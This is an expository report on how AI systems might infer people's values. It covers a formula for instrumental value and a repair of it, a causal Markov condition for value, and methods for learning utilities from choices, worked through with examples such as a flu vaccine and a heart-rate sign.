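De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have neglected these inferences because of how they usually represent values. Inverse reinforcement learning is the main technique for learning values from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward, a number that scores the states it reaches, and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. The inverse version starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

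One complaint is that researchers treat this reward function as a utility function, which in economics only records a preference ranking as numbers. Such a function leaves out Miriam's reason for wanting the vaccine, just as the single scores for her two options do.

The other complaint concerns the difference between reward and value. Reward is the basic score of a state, while value also includes what the state is expected to lead to. When a program sees Miriam choose the vaccine, it may conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. It has then mistaken a value she computed for one of the rewards she computed it from, and it cannot infer from her choice that she wants to avoid flu.

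This criticism applies to a program whose model leaves out flu, but inverse reinforcement learning can use a model that includes it. If the model represents having flu and how vaccination changes the chance of catching it, the program can assign the reward to staying well and explain the injection as a way to achieve that. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that world models, which predict how one state leads to another, provide the basic tools. The missing part is a method that uses them to learn which of a person's values derive from which others.

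### The formula

The paper's appendix proposes a way to calculate the value of any outcome:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is the intrinsic value of $o$, which is the same as its terminal value. The outcomes $x_1$ to $x_n$ are those that $o$ affects, according to the person's own picture of the world. $\text{Impact}(o,x)$ is the difference that $o$ makes to expected value by changing the probability of $x$. In its simple form, with $\neg$ for "not", it is

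$$\begin{aligned}\text{Impact}(o,x) = {} & \bigl[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\bigr] \\ & - \bigl[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\bigr]\end{aligned}$$

The probabilities are the person's own. For Miriam, $o$ is being vaccinated and $x$ is catching flu. The intrinsic value of the vaccination is −5, for the injection. Flu has a value of −100 and its absence a value of 0, so

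$$\text{Impact} = [-100 \times 0.1 + 0 \times 0.9] - [-100 \times 0.3 + 0 \times 0.7] = 20$$

and $V(o) = -5 + 20 = 15$, the same net value that her influence diagram gave.

Subtracting the second bracket separates the vaccine's contribution from how well Miriam would do without it. Suppose she has recently recovered from a similar virus, so her chance of flu is 0.1 with or without the vaccine. Her total expected utility after the injection is still −15, but the vaccine no longer reduces her risk, so its value falls from 15 to −5. De Font-Reaulx contrasts this with the standard calculation in reinforcement learning, which gives the total value of being in a state and so would not reflect the change.

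### Why the appendix replaces conditioning

The simple form uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which give the wrong value for anything that is only a sign of something good. For example, Daniel's low resting heart rate comes out as worth about 71 − 36 = 35 points to him. De Font-Reaulx therefore replaces $o$ with $do(o)$, which represents an imagined intervention in the person's own model of the world. The low heart rate then has a value of zero.

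The appendix then replaces $P(x \mid do(o))$ with $P(do(o) > x)$, the probability that $x$ would happen if someone brought about $o$. This "if … would" statement is called a subjunctive conditional. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 that expected utility should use the probabilities of such conditionals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. De Font-Reaulx uses them because a conditional probability does not imply a causal connection.

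That reason applies to $P(x \mid o)$, but the $do$ operator has already dealt with it, so $do(o)$ is enough for calculating derived values. In Pearl's causal models the two expressions have the same value, so the second replacement changes nothing. Outside those models, the replacement can introduce a new difficulty. If a coin toss is a matter of pure chance, it may be neither true nor false that the coin would land heads if someone tossed it. The probabilities of "it would land heads if tossed" and "it would land tails if tossed" may then not add up to one.

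Both replacements conflict with de Font-Reaulx's remark in the main text that Jeffrey-Bolker decision theory can represent Miriam's values. (Ethan Bolker supplied mathematics for Jeffrey's theory.) As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Jeffrey treats acts and outcomes alike as propositions, which a person can both believe and desire. Being vaccinated and being free of flu can therefore each have a value, as the paper requires. But Jeffrey's desirabilities use conditional probabilities, so they would restore the 35 points for Daniel's low heart rate.

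The paper therefore needs to combine Jeffrey's propositions with causal probabilities. A theorem by the philosopher James Joyce allows this, since it yields either evidential or causal decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities.

### A test on a chain

In the vaccine example, flu has terminal value and is one step away from the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx does not work through a longer chain. The test below and the repair that follows it are new derivations, not results from the paper.

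Suppose $o$ affects $x$, $x$ affects $y$, and only $y$ has terminal value. In a more detailed version of Miriam's case, $o$ is the vaccine, $x$ is flu and $y$ is a week of feeling wretched. That week is worth −100 to her, and for simplicity, we assume she has it if and only if she catches flu. If we leave out the injection for now, the vaccine's benefit should still be 20, because adding a step to the description changes nothing in her life.

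The value of flu comes out correctly:

$$V(x) = [-100 \times 1] - [-100 \times 0] = -100$$

But the formula for Impact also needs $V(\neg x)$, the value of not having flu. Applying the same rule to $\neg x$ gives

$$V(\neg x) = [-100 \times 0] - [-100 \times 1] = +100$$

Each number is a comparison with the other case, so the gap between them is 200, although having flu is only 100 points worse than not having it. The vaccine's impact through flu is then

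$$[-100 \times 0.1 + 100 \times 0.9] - [-100 \times 0.3 + 100 \times 0.7] = 80 - 40 = 40$$

which is twice the right answer. The doubling does not depend on these numbers, because $V(\neg x)$ is always $-V(x)$ when $x$ has no terminal value of its own. Each further intermediate step doubles the result again, so a chain with two of them gives four times the right answer.

The list of effects causes a second error. The vaccine affects both the flu and the wretched week, so a literal reading of the formula includes both, and the week adds another 20 for a total of 60. These errors can change a decision. If Miriam hated needles so much that the injection was worth −30 points to her, she should refuse the vaccine, because its net value would be 20 − 30 = −10. The formula would give +10 if it listed only the flu and +30 if it listed both.

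One possible fix is to set $V(\neg x)$ to zero and list only the direct effects of $o$. This gives the right answer for a simple chain but fails if the vaccine can also make Miriam feel wretched directly, by giving her a fever. Flu and feeling wretched are then both direct effects, and the benefit that runs through flu counts twice.

A more general repair is to add up terminal values only, and to compare their expected total in the two cases:

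$$V(o) = E\Bigl[\sum_i r(X_i) \Bigm| do(o)\Bigr] - E\Bigl[\sum_i r(X_i) \Bigm| do(\neg o)\Bigr]$$

The sum covers every variable in the graph, including $o$ itself, and $r(X_i)$ is the terminal value of the state that variable takes. With the injection back at −5, the vaccine's value is 15 again. Splitting flu into more steps doesn't change this value, because an intermediate step with no terminal value adds nothing to either total.

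The repaired formula also lets the value of a means depend on how it comes about. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a driver who wants to get into a car to go to the shop. Being in the car is usually a good means to that end, but not if the driver got in by tearing off the door with a steam shovel. The repaired formula can account for the missing door because it follows the consequences of $o$ all the way to the terminal values.

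This is the same subtraction of expected utilities used to compare two options in an influence diagram, except that $o$ can be any outcome, including one Miriam has no power to choose. An ordinary influence diagram is therefore not enough, because it only has to represent the effects of her decisions correctly. Here, the arrows leading out of $o$ must be causal too.

### What the system still needs to know

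Everything in the calculation depends on the person's beliefs. If Miriam thought the vaccine lowered her risk only from 0.3 to 0.25, its benefit to her would be 5 points, just enough to offset the injection, and its value would be zero. A system that used the true probabilities would overestimate how much she wants it. (Whether an assistant should act on a value that rests on a false belief is a further question, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open.)

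The difficulty is greater for the unprecedented outcomes that motivated the argument, because people's beliefs about them are as hard to observe as their values. People may have no beliefs at all about a new technology. The paper's definition is based on how a person would judge the outcome if she encountered it, but her judgment could depend on what she had been told about it. The method works best when the main consequences are obvious to everyone, as with the catastrophe that would kill millions. It works less well for a technology whose effects are in dispute.

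An earlier version of the argument won $5,000 in a 2023 contest for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, de Font-Reaulx conceded that it did not yet offer a practical solution and that it relied on empirical claims that could easily be false, such as claims about how accurately people predict one another's values. John Wentworth, one of the judges, found the idea novel and compared it to the way a graph can represent the structure of a probability distribution, but saw little technical development.

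The terminal values have to come from elsewhere. To show how messy human values appear, De Font-Reaulx lists examples including burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and Liverpool scoring a goal. Some of these may derive from something more basic, but a fan who wants Liverpool to score may have no further reason. The same applies to $r(o)$ for a new outcome. A system could correctly infer that Miriam would welcome a vaccine's protection but fail to infer that she is terrified of needles.

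Asking people which of their values are terminal will not always help. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of belief, and that people cannot list the whole network of reasons behind what they want. It recommends asking about hypothetical cases, though it warns that these can also mislead. A system could ask Miriam whether she would still want the vaccine if she were already immune. If she said yes, the system would have to look for a reason other than avoiding flu.

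## What does a causal graph imply about a person's utilities?

A causal graph may limit which of a person's utilities can depend on one another, though it does not determine how much she cares about anything. For example, a headache pill is worth more to someone who has a headache, because the pill relieves headaches. If she learned that it had no effect, her headache would stop being a reason to want it. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend 2026) develops a general rule from cases like this. If people's values follow the rule, an AI system that knows the causal relationships in someone's life can ask her fewer questions and keep most of her answers when the facts change. But the rule is about how people should value things, and someone can break it by valuing a sign of a good outcome even when the sign does not help cause that outcome.

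### Value given something else

The rule concerns conditional value, which is what one thing adds when another is already in place:

$$u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y)$$

We can define Miriam's utility for a set of facts as the sum of the table entries that those facts determine. Flu is worth −100 and flu together with a vaccination is worth −105, so the vaccination's value given flu is −5. Its value given no flu is also −5. Neither value includes the 20 points of protection, because the comparison holds flu fixed, leaving only the sore arm and the trip to the clinic. On this reading, a thing's terminal value is its value given all its effects.

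*Conditional desirability (1999)* interprets such numbers as the parts of a person's present attitude that come from considering the possibility that she has flu. They are not forecasts of what she would want after learning that she had it.

Vassend subtracts utilities rather than dividing them because utility scales, like temperature scales, have no natural unit or zero. Utilities of 100 and 50 have a ratio of 2, but adding 100 to every utility lowers the ratio to 1.33 and leaves the difference at 50. Under mild assumptions, subtraction is the only definition that remains valid under any change of unit or zero.

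One variable is value independent of another, given a third, if learning the second makes no difference to the conditional value of the first:

$$u(x \mid y, z) = u(x \mid z)$$

When $z$ is empty, this means that $u(x,y) = u(x) + u(y)$. This equation needs a zero point, and Vassend assigns zero utility to the empty set of facts.

### The condition

A variable's children are its direct effects, and its ancestors are its causes, direct or indirect. The causal Markov condition for value requires that, given a variable's children, its value does not depend on any other variable that is not one of its ancestors:

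$$u(X \mid \text{children of } X,\, N) = u(X \mid \text{children of } X)$$

Here $N$ is any set of variables that are neither ancestors nor children of $X$.

In the paper's main example, a doctor is deciding whether to give a hospital patient an antibiotic, which can relieve her symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction. Her symptoms and any reaction affect how long she stays, and all three affect her eventual welfare. A risk factor makes the reaction more likely, so at first it matters a great deal to the value of giving the drug. But if the doctor assumes that the patient will react badly, or assumes that she won't, the risk factor makes no difference to that value. If researchers found that the supposed risk factor did not cause the reaction, the condition would make it irrelevant to the drug's value even without either assumption.

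The graph must include every effect that two of its variables share, a requirement Vassend calls value sufficiency. Someone may think that the value of orange juice has nothing to do with her medication, then learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. If the graph omits the side effect, the condition will wrongly treat juice and medication as independent. The same would happen to the drug and the risk factor if the antibiotic graph left out the adverse reaction.

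The condition exempts a variable's own causes, so people can satisfy it and still care about how things came about. A runner, for example, may value a medal more because they trained for it. A motive is a cause of an act, so someone who judges acts by their motives can also satisfy the condition, as long as the motive is a variable in the graph.

A factor that makes the antibiotic more likely to work raises the expected utility of giving it, even though the factor adds no utility once the symptoms have gone. For simplicity, the paper's appendix writes an act's expected utility as the average of its conditional value given its direct effects, which leaves out the value of the effects themselves. For Miriam, this average is −5 with the vaccine and 0 without it, so she would stay at home if she chose by this average. The correct calculation uses the total utility of each outcome, which gives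 −15 with the vaccine and −30 without it, as before.

### Probability runs one way and value the other

The condition is a mirror image of the ordinary causal Markov condition, a central assumption of causal inference. Under the ordinary condition, someone who knows a variable's direct causes learns nothing more about it from anything that is not one of its effects. Vassend gets the condition for value by swapping causes and effects:

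| | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Passes from | causes to effects | effects to causes |
| What one holds fixed | direct causes | direct effects |
| What then becomes irrelevant | everything except the variable's effects | everything except the variable's causes |
| What the graph must include | every shared cause | every shared effect |
| How the parts combine | by multiplication | by addition |

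The last row refers to a decomposition. For the whole graph, or any part of it that contains all the children of its members, the total utility is a sum with one term per variable:

$$u(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u(X_i \mid \text{children of } X_i)$$

Vassend gives illustrative numbers for the antibiotic. High welfare adds 100, and a long stay subtracts 10 whatever the patient's welfare. Relief from symptoms adds 10 and an adverse reaction subtracts 30, both on top of their effects on her stay and her welfare. Giving the drug adds 5 if it relieves the symptoms without an adverse reaction. If it does, and her stay is short and her welfare high, the total is 100 + 0 + 10 + 0 + 5 = 115.

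This sum resembles the repaired version of de Font-Reaulx's formula, which added up terminal values only. It is more permissive because a variable's term can depend on the values of its children. For example, a long stay could reduce utility more if the patient leaves the hospital unwell than if they leave healthy.

A test called v-separation identifies all the value independences that the condition implies for a graph. Two variables pass the test if every path between them is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Holding the middle variable of a chain fixed blocks the path, and so does holding a shared effect fixed. A shared cause blocks the path unless that cause or any of its own causes is held fixed. The antibiotic, for instance, is a shared cause of relief and adverse reactions. Given that the patient has had the drug, relief may partly make up for a bad reaction,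 so the value of one can depend on the other even when her stay and welfare are fixed.

V-separation is d-separation, the test researchers already use for probabilities, applied to a graph with every arrow reversed. Vassend uses this to prove that v-separation finds every independence the condition implies. If two variables are not v-separated, some utility function satisfies the condition and makes them dependent. Vassend builds that function by taking logarithms of a probability distribution on the reversed graph, which turns products into sums.

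The decomposition also has a familiar special case. In reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation sets the value of a state equal to the reward there plus the value of what follows. Suppose the graph is a single chain of states and each state's term does not depend on the next state. That term is then a reward, and the sum becomes

$$u(\text{chain from } s_i) = r(s_i) + u(\text{chain from } s_{i+1})$$

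Vassend's version covers graphs that branch and terms that depend on children. Unlike the full Bellman equation, it contains no probabilities and no policy, though one can add probabilities by taking expectations. The chain must also be value sufficient. If two states in the chain share an effect that the model leaves out, this way of adding up rewards can fail.

### Asking about values in causal order

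Because each term involves only a variable and its children, an analyst can ask about values from the last effects back to the first causes. In the antibiotic example she would proceed as follows:

1. How good are high and low welfare for the patient?
2. How much does a long stay matter, given her welfare?
3. How much do relief and an adverse reaction each matter, given her stay and her welfare?
4. How much does having the antibiotic matter, given relief and an adverse reaction?

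The answers have to be on one scale, and the analyst can put them on one by asking the patient to choose between gambles that mix the cases.

The saving depends on the size and shape of the graph. For $n$ yes-or-no variables, a full list of outcomes has $2^n$ entries. Using the graph's structure, the procedure needs at most $n \times 2^{1+c}$ judgements, where $c$ is the largest number of children of any variable. The five variables in the steps above have 32 joint outcomes and need 30 judgements, so the saving is small. The full antibiotic graph has eight variables, three of which are background factors. It has 256 joint outcomes but needs only 42 judgements. With twenty variables and at most two children each, the list has more than a million entries, and the procedure needs at most 160 judgements.

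Vassend describes this growth as linear in the number of variables, which is true only while $c$ stays small, but money, sleep and health affect almost everything in a person's life. A variable with fifteen direct effects would need 65,536 judgements for its own term, unless the analyst could assume that most of the effects made no difference to that term.

A second procedure turns the causal graph into an influence diagram. It creates a utility node for each variable whose term is not always zero, then draws arrows into that node from the variable and its children. If the drug matters only for its effects, the antibiotic example gets four utility nodes, for relief, adverse reaction, stay and welfare. Miriam's graph gets two. They match *Health* and *Injection*, except that *Injection* has an extra arrow from *Flu*, which is redundant because the sore arm subtracts 5 points whether or not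 she has the flu. The procedure needs the list of variables with non-zero terms as input, so a system must first learn what the person cares about for its own sake.

### When the facts change

The decomposition also shows which answers a change in the graph can affect. When someone sets a variable from outside, the arrows into it disappear, so its parents lose a child and the analyst needs to reconsider only their terms. When someone discovers a new shared effect, the analyst must add a term for it and revise the terms for its direct causes. The juice drinker would reconsider only her utilities for the juice and the medication.

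Miriam's mismatched vaccine is a change of this kind. The arrow from *Vaccine* to *Flu* disappears, so only the term for *Vaccine* needs to be reconsidered. That term was −5 with or without flu, so it can stay at −5 now that flu is no longer an effect.

In Vassend's example, a doctor gives a second drug that prevents adverse reactions. The term for the antibiotic no longer depends on that reaction, and its value given relief falls from 5 to 2. The total for a patient who does well therefore falls from 115 to 112. The numbers are only illustrative, but the drop is odd, because in both cases the patient has the antibiotic, feels relief, has no adverse reaction, goes home soon and ends up well. If the second drug has a drawback, it belongs in a separate node. A system could have kept the old answer of 5 for patients without an adverse reaction and asked no new questions. The condition identifies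 terms that might need revision, but some of them won't.

### Three premises

Vassend derives the condition from three assumptions about a person's utilities:

- **Child mediation.** Given a variable's direct effects, its value does not depend on its more remote effects. The antibiotic can influence the length of the stay only through relief and adverse reactions, so once these are fixed, the stay has no further bearing on what the drug itself contributes.
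- **Utility modularity.** If setting a variable from outside leaves some part of the graph unchanged, the utilities for that part stay the same too.
- **The causal decision theory property.** After an intervention on a variable, its value given all its effects does not depend on anything outside them.

The proof divides the variables that are not causes of $X$ into two groups. Child mediation implies that the remote effects of $X$ are irrelevant. The third premise implies that everything else is irrelevant after an intervention on $X$, and modularity extends this result to the original graph.

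The second and third premises draw on causal decision theory, whose followers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Vassend argues that accepting the condition does not commit anyone to that theory, because the premises are sufficient for the condition but may not be necessary. That is fair as a point of logic, but no one has yet given evidential decision theorists a comparable argument for accepting the condition, and the example of Daniel's heart rate suggests why one would be hard to find.

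### Testing the condition on a good sign

According to Vassend, the frameworks that the condition can apply to include Jeffrey's theory, in which utility measures how welcome a piece of news is. The calculations in this test are new to this report.

Fitness causes both Daniel's low resting heart rate, $L$, and his feeling well, $W$. His expected utility before any news is 55, so set that to zero. Learning that his heart rate is low raises Daniel's expected utility to 70.9. Learning that he will feel well raises it to 100, and his heart rate then adds nothing:

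$$u(L) = 70.9 - 55 = 15.9$$

$$u(L \mid W) = u(L, W) - u(W) = 45 - 45 = 0$$

In the causal graph, $L$ has no children and $W$ is not one of its causes. The condition therefore requires these two numbers to be equal. They are not, so someone who values a low heart rate as a sign of feeling well violates the condition.

The decomposition also fails, because the total utility of a low heart rate and feeling well is 45, but the separate terms add up to 15.9 + 45 = 60.9. This is the double counting that Keeney warned about, except that here the low heart rate is a sign of feeling well rather than a means to it.

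The modularity premise fails for Daniel. It requires a low heart rate to have the same value whether it arises in the usual way or a drug causes it, but Daniel values it at 15.9 in the first case and 0 in the second. If he counted only the effects of a low heart rate, its value would be 0 in both cases and he would satisfy modularity.

The violation also depends on the graph. Two other graphs fit the same correlations, and Daniel's news values satisfy the condition on both. In $L \rightarrow F \rightarrow W$, a low heart rate causes fitness, which leads to feeling well, so the condition allows the value of a low heart rate to depend on $W$. In $W \rightarrow F \rightarrow L$, feeling well is a cause of the low heart rate, and the condition exempts causes. A system that assumed the condition and chose the graph that best fitted his answers would therefore reject the true graph, and it might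 conclude that slowing his heart would make him fit.

Jeffrey's theory also violates an assumption that Vassend says the standard theories satisfy automatically, which is that a variable that is value independent of several others together is also value independent of each of them. Suppose a woman bets on a fair coin for a prize worth 100 points, and the banker pays correctly 90% of the time. The news that she bet on heads is worth nothing by itself, or to someone who already knows how the coin landed and whether she was paid. But it is worth 90 − 50 = 40 points to someone who knows only that the coin landed heads. The proof that v-separation works relies on this assumption, so it does not cover Jeffrey's desirabilities in general.

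### A rule for people or a description of them?

Vassend presents the condition as one that rational decisions should often meet. The condition is part of a larger project on what makes desires rational. *Rational desire*, the project's entry in the European Union's research database CORDIS, gives the example of someone who lives in Alaska, hates snow and longs for tropical weather. The project treats the poor fit between these desires and the person's circumstances as a fault that reasoning could address.

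Most decision theorists require less than the new condition does. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley, 2015) limits the principles of rationality to consistency among a person's own attitudes and does not try to prescribe what anyone should value. The new condition also leaves people free to value anything, but it requires the pattern of their values to fit the causal facts.

An AI system that infers values needs to know how people actually value things, but the paper supports its condition with theorems and imagined cases and reports no experiments with people. Daniel's case gives us reason to expect that people will violate the condition, since being pleased by good news is ordinary and there is nothing wrong with it. The condition will often be false of the news values that people report, but it is more likely to hold for their answers about what they would want someone to bring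 about.

Vassend also suggests using v-separation to check whether someone's reported utilities are compatible with her causal beliefs. This does not require people to obey the condition. If Daniel's answers fail the check, he may be valuing a sign, or the graph may have a wrong arrow or lack a shared effect. Each possibility suggests a different follow-up question.

### Graphs that record preferences as they are

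Earlier researchers drew graphs of preferences without asking whether the links had a causal basis. In *CP-nets* (2011, first published in 2004), Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues ask the user which variables affect her preference about each item, then draw arrows from those variables to the item. In one example, a diner prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so an arrow runs from soup to wine, although the soup does not cause the wine. Under Vassend's condition, the diner's preference about one can depend on the other only if the soup and wine share an effect, such as how good the meal tastes.

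Another of their examples is harder to accommodate. Someone wearing a jacket and trousers of the same colour prefers a red shirt to a white one, because the white one would make the outfit too colourless. The look of the outfit consists in how the colours of the clothes go together, so the clothes constitute the look rather than cause it. A modeller who wants to keep the condition has to draw these constitutive links as if they were causal.

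*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013; originally a 1995 conference paper) studies when a utility function splits into a sum. Suppose a person assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone, and 0 to neither. They always prefer health to illness and wealth to poverty, but having both is worth more than the sum of the separate values. A gamble with a half chance of both and a half chance of neither is worth 2.5. If health and wealth each have a half chance independently, the gamble is worth only 2. The utility function therefore needs a term that contains both variables. A more general form, called generalised additive independence, allows the terms to cover overlapping groups of variables. Vassend's sum has this form, with the causal graph determining the groups.

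*Expected Utility Networks* (La Mura and Shoham, 2013, originally from 1999) uses separate links for probability and utility, and compares utilities by their ratios. For example, suppose a person's utility is 1 with neither health nor wealth, 2 with wealth alone, 3 with health alone and 6 with both. Health triples utility whether or not the person is wealthy, so the two are independent in the paper's sense. They are not additively independent, because health adds 2 without wealth and 4 with it. *Directed expected utility networks* (Leonelli and Smith, 2016) also represents probabilistic and utility dependence in one graph, and applies it to household food security.

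*Decomposed Utility Functions and Graphical Models for Reasoning about Preferences* (Brafman and Engel, 2010) is the most closely related work. It uses the same subtraction and shows that utility independence obeys the same algebraic rules as probabilistic independence. In its directed graphs, however, the arrows stand for preferences, and a variable's parents play the role that its children play in Vassend's graphs. All these graphs can represent Daniel's attachment to his heart rate as it is, but they contain no causal facts to compare it with, so they cannot show that the attachment is to a sign.

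In inverse reinforcement learning, many reward functions usually fit the same actions. Vassend proposes that the condition could rule some of them out, but the paper does not test this. The heart-rate example suggests testing whether the condition still helps when people value signs, or when the system starts with the wrong causal graph.

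## How are the utilities learned from choices and ratings?

An AI system can learn a person's utilities by working out which ones would have led her to act and speak as she did. The simplest method assumes she always takes the option that is best by her own standards, so each choice rules out some utilities. Real people are less consistent, so other methods allow for mistakes and treat each choice as making some utilities more probable than others. The same calculation can include ratings and stated reasons, and recent systems use language models to turn ordinary speech into evidence for it.

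### Choices as constraints

Suppose a system knows Miriam's beliefs about flu but none of her utilities. Write $L$ for how much she minds flu and $c$ for how much she minds the injection. The vaccine lowers her chance of flu by 0.2, so if she has it,

$$0.2 \times L > c$$

For her, flu is therefore more than five times as bad as the injection. The system can learn only the ratio $L/c$ in this way, because the unit of utility is arbitrary.

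Miriam's choices in other winters narrow the range. One year the vaccine would lower her risk of flu by 0.1 and she has it, so the ratio is above 10. Another year it would lower her risk by only 0.04 and she doesn't have it, so the ratio is below 25. (Her real ratio is 100 to 5, or 20.) These choices are informative because the vaccine's benefit is uncertain. If she were sure to catch flu without the vaccine and sure to avoid it with the vaccine, having it would show only that she minds flu more than a sore arm.

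The next winter the vaccine lowers her risk by 0.2 again, but Miriam forgets her appointment. If the system treats this as a deliberate choice, the ratio must be below 5. It must also be above 10, so no utilities fit everything she has done. If the system allows ties, the only solution is for $L$ and $c$ to both be zero. Someone who minds neither flu nor injections is indifferent between her options, so these utilities fit any behaviour and can't be used to predict what she will do.

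### Choosing among the utilities that fit

Before the missed appointment, every ratio between 10 and 25 fit Miriam's choices equally well. In 2001 Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit proposed a way to choose among such ratios. Their method starts with a prior probability distribution over people's utilities, treats each choice as a constraint, and picks a likely utility function from those that satisfy all the constraints. If most patients have ratios near 20, the system will guess about 20 for Miriam. Their method was for decision trees, but *Learning Influence Diagram Utility Function* (Lei, 2020) combines a prior with constraints in the same way for influence diagrams.

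A system may have no such prior. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005), a student project at Aalborg University, describes FLUF, a 2004 program that works without one. FLUF puts every utility on a scale from 0 to 1, finds the region that the constraints allow, and takes the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside as its estimate. For Miriam this gives a ratio of about 14.3. Nothing she did favours 14.3 over 20, so the estimate depends a good deal on the shape of the region.

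Both methods need more care when one decision follows another. Suppose Miriam could take an antiviral drug if she caught flu. The vaccine's value to her depends on whether she would take the drug, and the system may never have seen her ill. It could assume that she would do whatever was best for her. But what is best for her depends on the utilities the system is trying to find, and the constraints would no longer be linear inequalities.

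The 2001 method and FLUF respond by loosening the constraints until they hold no matter what she would do later. This never excludes her true utilities, but it lets in utilities that could not explain her behaviour. Hansen and colleagues instead fill in the missing decisions with guesses based on the decisions they have observed. In their experiments, both their new programs learned faster and more accurately than FLUF.

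All these methods take the diagram's arrows and probabilities as given. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit also assumed that the person is not using a similar method to learn about the observer, because otherwise the two could keep revising their predictions of each other forever. That assumption may fail for someone who knows that an assistant is learning from her and acts to teach it.

### When the choices conflict

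Strict constraints cannot account for Miriam's missed appointment. Nielsen and Jensen (2004) say in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* that people's real decisions are rarely consistent, so the existing methods may find only a trivial utility function. They treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from an underlying utility function and offer two algorithms for estimating it. One learns from a batch of choices, while the other adapts as choices come in, which suits people whose preferences change over time.

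In tests, both algorithms moved towards the true utility function even with very few observations. Measuring this requires a decision maker whose utilities are already known. The result therefore supports the algorithms for people who err in the way the model assumes, but real people may err in other ways.

A changed preference and a mistake can look the same at first. If Miriam has the vaccine one winter and refuses it the next in identical circumstances, she may have made a mistake, or she may have come to mind injections more. Hansen and colleagues tested their programs on three kinds of changing behaviour, which they call drift, fluctuation and noise, and the programs beat FLUF on these tests too. Their definition of noise includes recording faults, such as a bad network transmission, so the mistake may be the observer's rather than the person's.

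### A probability for every choice

The more general approach gives every choice some probability under every set of utilities. The person's decisions become chance nodes, as in Milch and Koller's construction. To learn utilities, a system also has to keep the unknown numbers in its model as latent variables, which it never observes directly. Write $\theta$ for all the unknowns and $y_1$ to $y_n$ for the person's observed behaviour. If each observation depends only on $\theta$, Bayes' rule gives

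$$P(\theta \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid \theta)$$

For choices, the usual rule is softmax, which makes better options more likely:

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta\, EU_\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta\, EU_\theta(b)}}$$

The sum covers all available options. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the option that is best for her. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

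Take the three earlier guesses for $L$, which were 10, 50 and 100, and set $\beta$ to 0.2. When the injection costs Miriam 5 points, having it is worth 0.2 × $L$ − 5, which comes to −3, 5 or 15. The softmax probabilities that she has it are then 0.35, 0.73 and 0.95. Multiplying each by the prior of one third and rescaling gives the second row of this table:

| What Miriam does | $L = 10$ | $L = 50$ | $L = 100$ |
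|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Has the vaccine at a cost of 5 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Has it again at a cost of 15 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Stays at home when the cost is 5 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Under the strict rule, her two trips to the clinic left only the guess of 100, and the missed appointment would have ruled out 100 too. Under softmax, all three guesses remain possible, though the missed appointment makes 50 the most probable.

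The answer depends heavily on $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1 instead of 0.2, the same three winters give $L = 50$ a probability of 0.99. At high values of $\beta$, the rule favours the guess under which the person's mistakes lose her the fewest points in total. Miriam loses 10 points if $L$ is 50 (two mistakes of 5 points each), 15 if it is 100 (one mistake), and 16 if it is 10 (two mistakes). In fact she forgot her appointment and $L$ is still 100, so the system has become almost certain of a wrong answer because it overestimated how carefully she chooses.

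A system can estimate $\beta$ together with the utilities. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with language models as the agents. It separates how an agent values outcomes from how it evaluates actions, because an agent with fixed preferences may value an action differently when it expects its partner to respond differently.

### Mistakes with a pattern

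Softmax models mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system using softmax could predict this person's behaviour well and still infer that they want to smoke.

Their alternative includes the bias in $\theta$. They use hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that arrives after a delay $d$ counts for only $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where $k$ measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 on day 30. The system infers the person's utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise level together.

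In one example, an agent walks around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. Over three trips it ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that doesn't account for impatience infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The fuller model, which does, gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the café, because the route to the café can lead past a doughnut shop, where the agent gives in to temptation. That probability is only slightly better than even, but it rises if the model assigns a low prior probability to very noisy choice.

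False beliefs matter in the same way. If the agent walks towards a noodle shop that is closed, the walk is evidence that it likes noodles only if it thought the shop was open.

People do not always choose by weighing up their options. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) connects several diagrams of the same decision and gives each a probability, to separate an agent's best strategy from what the agent will actually do. In the paper's example, two baseball managers each think the other will follow the experts' advice with probability 0.7 and work out the best response with probability 0.3.

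The same idea applies to Miriam, whose choice reveals much less if she may just be obeying her doctor. If she always weighs up her options, she is 2.7 times as likely to have the vaccine when $L$ is 100 as when it is 10. If instead there is a probability of 0.7 that she simply follows her doctor's recommendation to have it, the ratio falls to 1.2, so her choice is very weak evidence of how much she minds flu.

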